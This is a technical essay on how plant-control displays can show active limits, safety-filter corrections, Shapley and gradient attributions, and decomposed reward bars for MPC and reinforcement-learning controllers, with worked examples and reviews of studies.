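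MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nuclear and Process Control Plants*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces one of the old pages, which has about 30 fields for a single temperature. To see how close the temperature is to its upper limit, the operator has to find the reading (579.3) and the limit (600) and subtract. A controller of the size in the lecture has 20 to 30 CVs, each with a page like this. Another page shows the gain matrix as a grid of numbers, which is easy to misread even when it is tiny. Elnawawi's thesis presents a two-by-two matrix as an easy case but swaps its rows and columns, so it describes the second MV's effect on the first CV as the first MV's effect on the second CV.

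The redesign puts a small gauge beside each variable. A circle marks the present value on a line between two pairs of limits, those the operator has set and the wider hard limits that engineers allow. A clamp appears as a narrow pair of limits inside a wide one. Other marks show whether the optimizer is pushing the variable up, down or towards a resting value. A dashed line means the variable is "wound up". It appears to have room to move but can't, because something downstream, such as a valve, has reached the end of its travel.

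*Multivariable process matrix display and methods regarding same*, the MPC display patent mentioned earlier, describes the same gauges and places them around the gain matrix. The display can grey out the rows and columns of variables that play no part in the current solution. A log beside the controls for changing a limit records the old and new values and who changed them, and prompts that person for a reason. With a good log, operators could answer most questions about forgotten clamps.

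The patent also summarizes the controller's health in a single number, the count of free MVs minus the count of CVs at or beyond their limits. According to the patent, the controller can keep every CV in range while this number is zero or more. That claim is too strong, because a free MV can't help a CV it has no effect on. A controller with three free MVs and one CV at its limit may still be unable to keep that CV in range. The number can also underestimate the controller's room to act, because an MV at its upper limit can still move down. It is reasonable as a quick warning, but an operator shouldn't take a positive number as proof that the controller can keep every CV in range.

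Guerlain and colleagues say that effective interface design can significantly reduce the complexity of working with advanced automation and improve understanding of it. Their abstract gives no measurement for either claim. The task analysis is good evidence that the old screens were poor, but not that operators diagnose faults faster or take over better with the new one. Commercial uptake doesn't settle the question either. Elnawawi and colleagues heard from industry contacts that the product "was not implemented as widely as expected", but they don't say why. They also found many of the same problems in commercial packages two decades later.

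### A refinery with 400 trends

The newer tools come from a fluid catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, at the Burnaby refinery in British Columbia. Its controller has 44 inputs (MVs and measured disturbances) and 64 CVs. That adds up to 108 variables, although Elnawawi and colleagues elsewhere give the total as 104. Each variable has a measurement, a target and two limits, so there are more than 400 lines to plot.

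One tool colours the gain matrix green for positive gains, red for negative ones and white for none, and lets the user sort and filter it. It leaves out the sizes of the gains because they vary so much that most would look identical. The other tool, the Dynamic Constraint Map, has a row for each variable and a column for each minute. Each cell's colour shows whether the variable was free, at its upper or lower limit, or given up.

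Elnawawi and colleagues tried the tools on two past incidents. In one, the feed-rate target dropped away from its usual upper limit. They removed every variable whose status hadn't changed during the period, which left about 30 candidates. Using the trends and gains for those, they traced the drop to the de-ethanizer, a distillation column downstream. For several hours the controller had been adding steam there to keep the bottom product and a tray temperature within limits. The steam raised the pressure drop across the column until it reached its limit, and the controller then cut the feed at the front of the unit. Plant engineers thought that lighter crude oil and a build-up of two-carbon molecules had started the problem.

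In the other incident, the controller repeatedly lowered the temperature at the outlet of the riser, where the cracking happens, because the pressure difference across a catalyst valve was at its lower limit. If that difference falls too far, oil can flow backwards into the regenerator and cause an explosion. The controller had three ways to protect the limit. The preferred one, the pressure difference between the reactor and the regenerator, had no range left, so the controller used the next in order of cost, the riser temperature. This looked like a malfunction, but an operator who took over simply to restore the temperature would have been working against the protection. A trend of the temperature alone would not have shown the operator this.

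Both cases strongly support showing active limits. They are weaker evidence about the tools, because the tools' designers chose the incidents and investigated them with help from plant engineers. The designers received informal feedback from engineers but ran no formal usability study. They report that the map isolates the key variables in a few minutes, which is quick for an engineer reviewing yesterday's upset but slow for an operator dealing with one.

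The filtering step can also hide clamps. A variable that somebody clamped last week has one unbroken colour across the whole map, so the filter removes it. Elnawawi and colleagues advise checking the removed variables later when looking for a root cause, but given Boder's experience, it would be better to check for clamps at the start.

Industrial tools had changed little by 2023, when *Data Visualization for Large-Scale, Industrial Model Predictive Controllers* (Lim, Elnawawi and colleagues) described them as awkward, static tables.

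### Limits in a learned controller

The simplest constraint margin is the limit minus the measurement. It is as accurate as the instrument, whether a PID loop, an MPC or a neural network runs the pump. It doesn't show whether the limit influences the controller. A policy might hold a tank just below its high limit because training penalized overflows, or because that level scored well for other reasons. The four-tank policy has no limits in its state or its reward, so although the water may be at the rim, no limit is active in the sense that it is for an LP.

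Engineers can bring limits in through constrained reinforcement learning. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the usual approach, which defines a cost, such as one point for every minute above a limit, and a budget $d$ for the expected total. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the problem as

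$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \left[J(\pi)-\lambda\left(J_C(\pi)-d\right)\right]$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, $J_C$ is its expected total cost, and $\lambda$ is a multiplier. Training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting $\lambda$, which tends to rise while the policy is over budget.

It would be a mistake to display this $\lambda$ as a sign that a limit is active, even though it has the same name as the LP's multiplier. The LP produces a multiplier for each limit on every cycle, based on the plant's current state. The trained $\lambda$ is a single number for an average over all of training, and it stays the same afterwards whether the tank is half empty or about to overflow. A policy can also meet the budget and still exceed the limit. In an exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two policies earn 90 and 70 and have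 costs of 12 and 5, against a budget of 8. Only the policy that earns 70 is acceptable, and if the cost counts minutes above a limit, that policy still spends some time there. The final value of $\lambda$ may also depend partly on when training stopped, because the multiplier can swing up and down during training, a problem that *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) tries to reduce.

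A multiplier that changes with the state is more useful. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), on motion planning for self-driving cars, trains a network to produce one. In theory, zero means that the constraint is inactive, a finite value means that the car is on the boundary, and infinity means that the car can no longer satisfy the constraint. This is close to what an operator would want from a warning light. But the theory applies to the optimal multiplier, which the network only approximates, and in practice "infinite" means above a threshold that the developers chose. Like the LP's multiplier, it doesn't show the distance to the constraint.

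The same system has a second critic, which predicts constraint cost instead of reward. A plant could have one for each limit, so that the display could name the limit at risk. The score would still be hard to interpret, because it estimates future violations under the policy and isn't in units of temperature or level. With one point for each step above the limit and a discount factor of 0.9, a score of 0.48 could mean a 48% chance of a one-step violation immediately or a certain one seven steps later. The policy can also run without the critic, so a high score doesn't show that the limit influenced the latest move.

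### Safety filters

A safety filter provides the closest equivalent to the LP's active limits. It is a separate calculation that checks each move the policy proposes and changes any that are unsafe. A display can show the proposed move, the applied move and the limit that forced the change.

The textbook gives a simple rule for such a filter. Let $h$ be the margin, for example the high limit minus the tank level on a normalised scale, and require that

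$$h_{t+1}\ge(1-\eta)\,h_t$$

With $h=0.5$ and $\eta=0.2$, the next margin must be at least 0.4, so the level may use at most a fifth of the remaining margin in one step. Suppose each volt on the pump reduces the margin by 0.025 per step and the policy proposes 8 volts. The margin would fall to 0.3, so the filter cuts the voltage to 4. The screen could then show "proposed 8, applied 4, high level".

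The 4-volt correction is a fact about the controller, and so is the present margin if $h$ comes directly from a measurement. The next margin is an estimate because it depends on the filter's model. If each volt actually uses up 0.03, the margin will fall to 0.38 and break the rule while the display shows the rule as satisfied.

A safety filter's correction can puzzle an operator when the tank level is still far from its limit. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a perfect filter as one that intervenes only when the proposed move would take the system out of its safe set. This set contains the states from which some sequence of moves can keep the system safe indefinitely. A tank can leave it long before overflowing if enough water is already on its way. To explain the correction, the display would have to show the boundary of the safe set as well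 as the level limit.

Predictive safety filters look ahead to check a proposed input against the limits. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) uses one on a real construction vehicle with a learned speed controller. The filter solves a small MPC problem around the proposed input to calculate a backup trajectory that respects the constraints over a finite period, with a conservative margin for model errors. On a plant display, this trajectory could help someone taking over, because it shows a way to stay within limits from the present state. However, the distance between the trajectory and a limit is a forecast margin, so its accuracy depends on the model and the allowance for its errors.

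Some safety filters learn their constraints. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) combines a learned safety critic with a filter that uses a linear approximation of the critic near the proposed move. The approximation gets worse as the filter changes the move more, so the largest corrections, which an operator would most want explained, are the least reliable. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the coefficients of a filter but keeps its form as a readable optimisation problem, with a condition that guarantees safety if it holds. The paper leaves extending that guarantee to uncertain systems for future work. Engineers would also have to check that a learned constraint corresponds to, say, the high-level limit before giving it that label.

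The receding-horizon method adds a training penalty that teaches the policy to propose moves close to those the filter would allow, so the filter makes fewer and smaller corrections. A display that shows only corrections would then be blank most of the time, even when the policy is steering the plant around a nearby limit. Showing the remaining headroom would help. If the policy proposes 3 volts and the filter would allow 4, the display can show 1 volt of headroom and name the high-level limit, even though the filter has changed nothing.

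## Can a display show which measurements drove a move?

When a safety filter changes a move, a display can show which limit caused the change. Most of a policy's moves have no such label because they come from a neural network that takes in all the readings together. An operator who sees a compressor start may want to know which reading the controller reacted to. To answer this, researchers usually use gradient sensitivity or Shapley attribution, which can give quite different results for the same move.

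### Sensitivity and credit

Gradient sensitivity is how much the move would change if one reading changed slightly and the others stayed the same. It is the partial derivative of the controller's output with respect to that reading.

Shapley attribution takes the difference between the controller's actual move and the move it would make at a baseline set of readings, and divides that difference among the inputs. Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among the players of a game. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a widely used set of techniques, approximates it for machine-learning models.

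Take a controller that reads a temperature $T$ and a pressure $P$, both on scaled units, and makes the move

$$f=2T+3P+TP$$

At a baseline of $T=P=0$ the move is 0. Now $T=1$ and $P=2$, so the move is 10. To divide the 10, change the inputs from their baseline values to their current ones, one at a time. If $T$ changes first, the move goes from 0 to 2, and $P$ then takes it to 10, which gives credits of 2 and 8. If $P$ changes first, it gets 6 and $T$ gets 4. The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders: 3 for $T$ and 7 for $P$. For $n$ inputs, the credit of input $i$ is

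$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

where $S$ runs over every set of the other inputs, $v(S)$ is the move when only the inputs in $S$ are known, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before $i$.

The gradients at the same point are $2+P=4$ for the temperature and $3+T=4$ for the pressure, so a small change in either reading would alter the move equally, although the pressure has more than twice the credit. Both results are correct. They differ even more if the valve can't go beyond 8. The controller's output then stays at 8 and both gradients are zero, so a sensitivity display would be blank, while the Shapley credits would be 2 for the temperature and 6 for the pressure.

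Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, show that the Shapley value is the only division that meets a short list of fairness conditions. For instance, the credits must add up to the whole difference, and an input that never changes anything must get none. But these conditions leave the baseline open, and the credits depend on it heavily:

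| Baseline | Move at baseline | Credit to $T$ | Credit to $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T=0,\ P=0$ | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| $T=0,\ P=2$ | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| $T=2,\ P=1$ | 9 | −3.5 | 4.5 |

The controller, the readings and the final move are the same in every row. On a plant, the baseline could be the design point, last month's average or the conditions just before an upset. The conditions before an upset are probably the most useful to an operator, who usually wants to know why something changed. The screen should state the chosen baseline beside the bars.

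Designers also have to choose which output to divide among the measurements. Beechey and colleagues distinguish an agent's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour and predictions of the outcome. In their example of a car that follows road signs, the arrow on a sign determines which way the car turns, while the distance on the sign only helps predict how far the car has left to go. Similarly, a feed quality reading could have a large effect on a critic's score even if it has no effect on how the policy sets the valve. Bars under the heading "why this move" must therefore be calculated from the policy's output, not the critic's.

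### The compressed-air study

In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for the compressed-air supply of a tool factory. The controller runs three 30 kW compressors, two with variable speed and one with a fixed speed that is either on or off. Its inputs are the system pressure, a forecast of air demand up to 25 seconds ahead, and the current level of each compressor. The reward penalises electricity cost, excess pressure and switching the fixed-speed compressor too often.

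The controller learned in a simulation fitted to about two weeks of factory data. In a replay of one representative day of recorded demand, it kept the pressure lower than the factory's own controller had and used about 4% less energy. One day is weak evidence for the saving, and the controller has not yet run the real compressors.

Bezold and colleagues then tested how the policy responded to changes in its inputs. They held the pressure at values from 7.9 to 8.3 bar while raising the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. At the lower pressures, the controller's output rose with demand and jumped where the policy brought in another compressor. Next, they averaged the sizes of the gradients over 800 random states. Finally, they ran SHAP on 120 random states, with 1,024 others as the background. Both methods ranked pressure first, usually followed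 by the first forecast value. The rankings disagreed in one set-up, where only SHAP put a compressor's level above the forecast.

A random state can combine a pressure, a forecast and compressor levels that would never occur together, so these averages may not describe a normal shift. For SHAP, Bezold and colleagues also added up the outputs of all the compressors before dividing the credit among the inputs. An input that raised one compressor by 0.3 and lowered another by 0.3 would get no credit, even if it was the whole reason for the swap. This might hide some of the influence of the compressor levels, which got little credit overall.

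They also ran SHAP on a barely trained version of the policy, and it ranked one compressor's level as the most important input. They call this result incorrect and conclude that attributions are meaningful only once the controller has learned a sensible strategy. But a bad controller may really be reacting to the wrong input, in which case the attribution is correct and very useful. Whether an attribution looks physically sensible depends on the quality of the controller as well as the accuracy of the explanation, so that accuracy needs to be tested separately.

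Bezold and colleagues interpreted all the plots themselves and report no test with an operator, so the study is evidence about what an engineer can learn from attributions before deploying a controller.

### Inputs that never move

Researchers have applied attribution to learned controllers since at least 2020. *An Overview of the Prospects and Challenges of Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists papers by Zhang and colleagues from 2020 and 2021 that applied SHAP to emergency control of power grids. More recent work has extended attribution to other equipment, including the pumps and valves of a water network, which Naith (2025) ran with several cooperating learned controllers.

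*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) is one of the few cases where the controller ran real equipment. The controller heated an occupied house in Madrid, but the SHAP analysis used a simulation of the house. Indoor temperatures, humidity and the time of day or year got the most credit. The temperature setpoints got almost none because they stayed constant throughout the simulation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Local Interpretability for Transparent Microgrid Resilience Energy Management* (2025) similarly found that, in a small local power network during a cyclone, a low-priority load that never varied had no significant influence on the battery's moves.

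An input at its baseline gets no credit, even if the controller would respond strongly to a change in it. Plants have many such inputs because low-level control loops hold them steady. The bar for a cooling jacket's temperature might be empty for months, then be the largest on the display the day its loop fails. Bezold and colleagues give a related reason for the compressors' low sensitivity scores: the policy only chooses setpoints, which other controllers carry out, so it has little need to know the current levels. Later in the paper, they suggest other reasons and leave the question open.

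Some inputs also depend on what the controller did earlier. For example, a policy may set a flow target that a flow loop meets by opening a valve. If the valve position is one of the policy's inputs, a large bar for "valve position" partly shows the influence of the policy's own last move.

*Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026) rejects SHAP for reinforcement learning as unstable because policies depend on whole trajectories. That is a fair objection to dividing credit for an outcome, but a policy without memory computes each move from the current inputs alone, so the objection doesn't rule out using SHAP to explain a single move. The paper instead removes a measurement, trains the controller again and compares the profit. Without humidity, the best battery controller's profit fell from €568 to €32.50, and without current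 demand it rose to €591. Another controller did better without its battery's charge level as an input, probably because of chance variation in training. The comparison could help someone decide which sensors to buy, but because each run produces a new controller, it doesn't show which measurements the controller in operation is using.

### Sensors that carry the same information

Plants often measure important quantities twice, and many other readings rise and fall together. Suppose two thermometers, $A$ and $B$, sit on the same pipe and always agree. Their average reading is 0 and they now both read 1. Three different policies would all make a move of 2:

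| Policy | Credit to $A$ and $B$, filling gaps independently | Credit to $A$ and $B$, filling gaps from the other sensor |
|---|---|---|
| $2A$ | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| $A+B$ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| $5A-3B$ | 5 and −3 | 1 and 1 |

A network can't run with an input missing, so the calculation has to fill in a value, and the columns differ in how that value is chosen. The marginal method, in the middle column, draws the missing reading from that sensor's usual range and ignores the other sensor. The conditional method, in the right-hand column, infers the missing reading from the known thermometer. Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional method and acknowledge that it can give credit to an input the model never uses, as it does to $B$ in the first row.

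The marginal credits are better for an operator worried about a faulty instrument. If $A$ drifts up by 1 and $B$ doesn't, the three moves change by 2, 1 and 5, and only the middle column distinguishes these cases. But the marginal method feeds the network combinations that may never have appeared in its training data, such as one thermometer hot and the other cold, so the network's response to them may be arbitrary.

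This problem also occurs outside invented examples. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a neural controller relied mostly on how heavily loaded the power lines were, but simpler models trained to imitate its actions relied mostly on how the grid was connected.

Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, found the same ambiguity within one controller. Their robot arm received its joint angles and the distance from its gripper to a lever, which depends on those angles. For the same push on the lever, the standard method gave more credit to the distances and a causal version gave more to the joints. The causal version includes the effect an input has by changing other inputs, but a person has to specify which inputs affect which. Remman and colleagues had to enter some links they knew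 were false because the software required a strict order. A plant would be harder to describe this way, since feedback loops and recycle streams make many variables both cause and effect.

Correlation also matters when engineers use Shapley values to find a faulty sensor. Fang and Blum (2026) analyzed an ideal anomaly detector in *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization* and proved that, when the sensors are independent, a Shapley test makes the same decisions as checking each sensor's own anomaly score. With two strongly correlated sensors and a constant error on one, the Shapley test is better if the correlation is positive, as with thermometers on the same pipe, and worse if it is negative, as with flows through two parallel branches with a fixed total.

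### Memory and computing time

A bar chart of current readings can also leave out the real reason for a move. For example, when a PID loop holds a level steady at its setpoint, the present error is zero, but the output may still be 60% because of the errors the loop has accumulated. An attribution over the present error would show nothing contributing to that output.

A learned controller's memory can be much harder to read. The compressed-air policy includes an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network layer that carries information from one step to the next. Bezold and colleagues nevertheless call the policy Markovian, meaning that only the current state matters, and they don't say what they put in the memory when they tested isolated states. A display could treat the memory as one more input, but a single bar labelled "memory" wouldn't show which past readings mattered. Dividing the credit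 among those readings would be more informative, but ten sensors and sixty past steps would need 600 bars.

Computing time also limits the method. An exact calculation considers every combination of known and unknown inputs, which means 64 combinations for the four-tank controller's six inputs, about a million for 20 inputs and more than $10^{15}$ for 50. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train a second network to estimate the credits directly, which would make a live display practical. But that network learns from states the controller visits, so its estimates are likely to be worst in unusual states, when an operator is most likely to look at them.

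### What an operator could do with a bar

Even a perfect attribution explains only the controller's decision, not the plant's behavior. In the Madrid house, rooms sometimes grew too warm while their heating valves were fully closed. An attribution for the closed valves might well have ranked indoor temperature as the most important input. But someone who wanted a cooler room needed to know that the main cause of the overheating was sunshine through the windows.

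The same gap could be dangerous when an instrument breaks. If a pressure transmitter sticks at a low reading, the compressed-air controller will call for more air and pressure will have the largest bar, just as it would after a real fall in pressure. The explanation is true and looks sensible, so it could reassure the operator when the transmitter has failed. Pathak, Srinivasan and Srinivasan, in *Enhancing Human Operators Trust in MPC Controllers Through an Explainable AI Methodology*, explain MPC to operators with the stated aim of increasing trust, but more trust would do harm here. Chat tools like the one by Kim and colleagues can call SHAP and put the bars into words, but that wouldn't fix the problem.

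On most days an operator would also learn little from the bars, since operators already know that compressors respond to pressure and demand. A normally small bar that suddenly becomes large is more useful, because it is a reason to check that instrument. A display could make such changes easier to notice by showing each credit beside its usual range. The perturbation curves would probably be more useful still, since they show the demand at which the next compressor will start, and an operator can compare that with what actually happens.

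Attribution seems more useful to engineers than to operators. Humidity ranked high in the simulated Madrid house, but humidity in the real house behaved differently because people took showers and left the bathroom door open, which the researchers had to add to their simulation. If an input ranks high and the simulator models it badly, engineers have a good reason to fix the simulator before the controller goes live.

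For an operator who suspects a sensor, a simpler display would be more useful. It could run the policy twice, once with the suspect reading and once with the backup, and show both moves. If the suspect thermometer $A$ reads 2 and the backup $B$ reads 1, the policy $5A-3B$ makes a move of 7. Replacing $A$'s reading with $B$'s gives a move of 2. The operator can see how much the move depends on that one instrument, in the units of the valve, without choosing a baseline. If the two moves are far apart, the operator can switch to the backup or take the valve into manual while someone checks the thermometer.

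## Can a display show which objective a move serves?

Attribution links a move to measurements, but an operator may want to know what the move is for. *Explaining deep reinforcement learning based control strategy optimization* applied SHAP to the controller of an industrial cooling system. The controller's decisions depended mainly on conditions inside the system and only slightly on the electricity price. It may still have been reducing cost, because if cooling without the chiller is always cheaper, a controller can save money all year without reacting to the price.

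Most learned controllers, including the compressed-air one that Bezold and colleagues trained, serve several objectives, which engineers add into one reward. An ordinary critic learns only the total. Reward decomposition keeps the parts separate, so a display can draw a bar for each objective.

### One critic per objective

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), train a separate critic for each type of reward. On a plant, the types might be energy, product quality and equipment wear. If the reward is the sum of its types, so is the value of a move:

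$$r=\sum_c r_c \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

This holds only if all the critics predict the results of the same future moves, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that. In Q-learning, a standard method for controllers that pick the highest-scoring move, each update uses the score of the best next move. Suppose the next choice is between high steam (energy −5, quality 0) and low steam (energy −1, quality −6). The controller will choose high steam because its total is −5, compared with −7 for low steam. But if each critic uses its own best next move, the energy critic learns −1 from low steam and the quality critic learns 0 from high steam. These add up to −1, a total that neither choice can achieve.

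The remedy is to find the next move that is best overall and use it to update every critic:

$$a^{+}=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$
$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a)+\alpha\left[r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a^{+})\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are the learning rate and discount factor as before. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that each part converges to its correct value when the critics are tables. They also tested trained networks on a grid game small enough to solve exactly, and the parts matched the true values almost perfectly. The older method, with independent critics, failed on the same game. Its agent stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall, because one critic's score included the treasure, another's included gold elsewhere on the map, and their sum was higher than the score for taking the treasure and ending the game.

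Q-learning has to compare every possible next move, which is impractical for a valve that can take any position. With an actor-critic controller, engineers can use the policy's own next move as $a^{+}$, but this slightly changes what the bars mean. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, find reward decomposition appealing because it avoids some of the concerns about rationalising behaviour after the fact. That is fair for a controller that picks the highest total, since the bars are the numbers it compared. But a policy network computes its move without using the critics' scores, and it may choose a move that they score below another one.

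### Why move A beats move B

Suppose the critics score two possible moves like this:

| | Energy | Quality | Wear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | −4 | −1 | −1 | −6 |
| Move B | −2 | −5 | −0.5 | −7.5 |
| A minus B | −2 | +4 | −0.5 | +1.5 |

A wins by 1.5 because a quality gain of 4 outweighs losses of 2 and 0.5, including one on energy. Only the bottom row shows this. An operator who looks only at the bars for A might think the move is mainly about energy, because that bar is the longest.

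Juozapaitis and colleagues also give a rule for shortening the explanation. Under this rule, the display lists A's advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds the total of its disadvantages, $d=2+0.5=2.5$. Quality alone is enough, because 4 is more than 2.5. The display then lists just enough disadvantages to show why every listed advantage is needed. It adds them, largest first, until their sum exceeds $v$, the total of the listed advantages minus the smallest one. Here $v=4-4=0$, so energy alone is enough. The shortest sufficient explanation is therefore "better quality, despite higher energy use", which leaves out wear.

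This explanation isn't always shorter than the full chart. If the gain of 4 were split into 2.2 for quality and 1.8 for throughput, A would need both to overcome 2.5. Then $v=2.2$, energy's 2 would no longer be enough, and wear would have to be included again. With three or four objectives, an operator could just as well read the whole chart. The rule is more useful for agents with many types of reward, such as the video-game agent that Juozapaitis and colleagues mention, which had more than ten.

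The explanation also depends on which move is used as B. For a valve, holding the present position is a sensible default. But B's scores apply only if the learned controller takes over again after one step, so they don't predict what would happen if the operator switched to manual and kept the valve at B.

### Getting the parts from a simulator

Engineers can also estimate the parts for a controller that they trained with a single critic. Kim and colleagues did this for the four tanks. They split the reward code into its terms (a language model wrote the new code), simulated the plant under the policy from the current state, and added up the discounted terms separately:

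$$Q_c(s,a)\approx r_{c,0}+\gamma\,r_{c,1}+\gamma^{2}\,r_{c,2}+\cdots$$

where $r_{c,t}$ is the simulated reward for objective $c$ after $t$ steps. This needs no retraining, but the parts are only as good as the simulator. They may not add up to the critic's own score either. The four-tank controller's training method, soft actor-critic, also gives credit for random variation in the moves, and that credit isn't in the reward code.

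In one example, the chart showed a large negative score for the error in $h_2$ just after a move, and the system's written answer was that the move was aimed primarily at reducing that error. The score doesn't support this answer. A tank level can't reach a distant setpoint in 20 seconds, so the score would be large and negative after almost any move. A second simulation with a different move would show whether the original move helped reduce the error in $h_2$.

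### The experiment with reward bars

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known test of reward bars on people. The study recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. They watched a trained agent play a simple war game in which a tank had to attack one of four objects on each map. The agent's six critics covered damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities.

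One group saw reward bars, and another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the map that most affect the scores. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the attack before seeing the agent's move and any explanation. At the end they described how the agent worked, and the researchers marked the descriptions against four basic facts worth 25 points each.

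People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). The published variance table implies a gap of about 23 points. Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement over none, although the two groups with bars, taken together, did better than the two without (p = 0.012). Some of this gain may be less impressive than it sounds, because one of the four facts was that the agent maximises its score, which people could almost read off the bars.

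The bars revealed a flaw in the critics, which predicted heavy damage to friendly forts even when the agent attacked enemies. All eight participants who noticed this had seen the bars. Training had updated the critics using the moves the agent actually made, including random exploratory ones, so the scores still allowed for accidental attacks that the trained agent no longer made. The bars accurately showed the scores the controller added up to choose a move, but those scores overestimated the damage to friendly forts.

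The prediction results were much less encouraging. At three decisions, people with both explanations were the least accurate and those with none the most. Bars helped at three other decisions, where none of the six critics covered the enemy tank and the agent ignored it unless there was no other enemy to attack.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) found in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* that people with bars reported more mental demand than people with saliency maps alone. Those who saw only bars also referred less often to the current state of the game when they justified their predictions, and some tried to guess the next set of bars instead. In a control room, an operator could similarly end up studying the chart while the plant drifts. Participants had eight minutes for most decisions. Those with both explanations ran out of time 17 times,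 compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. But they also had more saliency maps to view than the maps-only group, so the experiment doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of combining the two explanations.

Anderson and colleagues concluded that no single explanation suits every person or situation, and suggested offering explanations on demand. They ran their sessions in autumn 2018, using a game that offered four choices. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment in 2025 or 2026, or tried it with plant operators. One successor, *Integrating Policy Summaries With Reward Decomposition For Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combined the bars with selected examples of an agent's behaviour and reported significant benefits for both methods. User tests are rare in explainable reinforcement learning generally, and Saulières counts 55 among 238 papers.

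### Points and physical units

The bars are in reward points, and engineers decide how many points each objective is worth. According to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and ventilation control, the ratio of the energy and comfort weights sets the balance between the two. In *Numbers Beat Words* (2026), which uses the same kind of four-tank process, the penalty on pump movement has a weight of 0.75, the smallest at which the best controller stopped swinging the pumps between extremes. Choosing the weight this way is sensible for getting smooth control, but it doesn't measure pump wear. In the example above, multiplying the wear weight by four would make A and B tie without any change in the equipment.

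Showing people the weights probably wouldn't help much. In the user study from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), people had to pick the reward functions that would produce better policies. When they saw only the reward functions, 55% did no better than random choice.

A more useful chart would show physical amounts. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) learns the expected future amount of each thing that earns reward and applies the weights afterwards:

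$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c w_c\,\psi_c(s,a)$$

where $\psi_c$ is the discounted amount and $w_c$ its weight. Suppose a gigajoule of energy costs 0.5 points and a tonne of off-specification product costs 2. Move A then uses 4 gigajoules more than B and avoids 2 tonnes of bad product. An operator can argue with that, and also with the exchange rate of 4 gigajoules per tonne. The amounts would still understate later consumption because of the discount, and the method does little for a squared level error, which has no unit that an operator would use.

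Physical quantities can also contain assumptions. *PIRS* (2026), a building controller, bases its comfort reward on a model of heat exchange between the body and the room. The model assumes light clothing from June to September and clothing with twice the insulation in other months, so a comfort bar could jump on 1 October even if the room hadn't changed.

Energy control already has most of what such charts need. *SINERGYM* (2024), a building simulator, can show each term of the reward separately at each step, though these are current scores, not predictions. In *Explainable deep reinforcement learning for resilient and battery-aware microgrid control*, Nejati Amiri and Guéniat use a reward that combines the resilience of a small power network with battery life, so a chart could show one bar for each. But the closest application to a process plant still seems to be the simulated four tanks.

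### Missing bars and giant bars

Because the parts add up exactly to the total, the chart looks complete even when the designer left something out. The four-tank chart can't have a bar for overflow, since the reward has no such term. An objective also loses its bar when it is moved out of the reward. The HVAC review describes controllers that treat air quality as a fixed constraint, which guarantees ventilation whatever the policy does. The energy bar would still include the energy used for fresh air, but no air-quality bar would show why it was used.

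A wrong critic is harder to spot, especially when the bars show small differences between large estimates. If the quality critic scores B too low by 2, B is actually the better move. One simple check is whether each estimate has a sign that is possible for it. Juozapaitis and colleagues found large positive scores for penalties that can never be positive, and traced them to small errors early in training that later updates had amplified. They saw these errors only because they had separated the reward into parts. Engineers could run the same check on a wear critic before commissioning, but it wouldn't catch an error with the right sign.

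Safety limits cause a different problem. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) notes that process-control engineers mostly put constraints into the reward as penalties. If the penalty for lifting a relief valve is 1,000 points, an immediate 20% chance of lifting it produces a bar of −200, and a quality difference of 4 would be invisible on the same axis. In calm conditions, A's lead of 1.5 would disappear if A raised that chance by 0.15 percentage points. Few critics are likely to estimate rare events that accurately.

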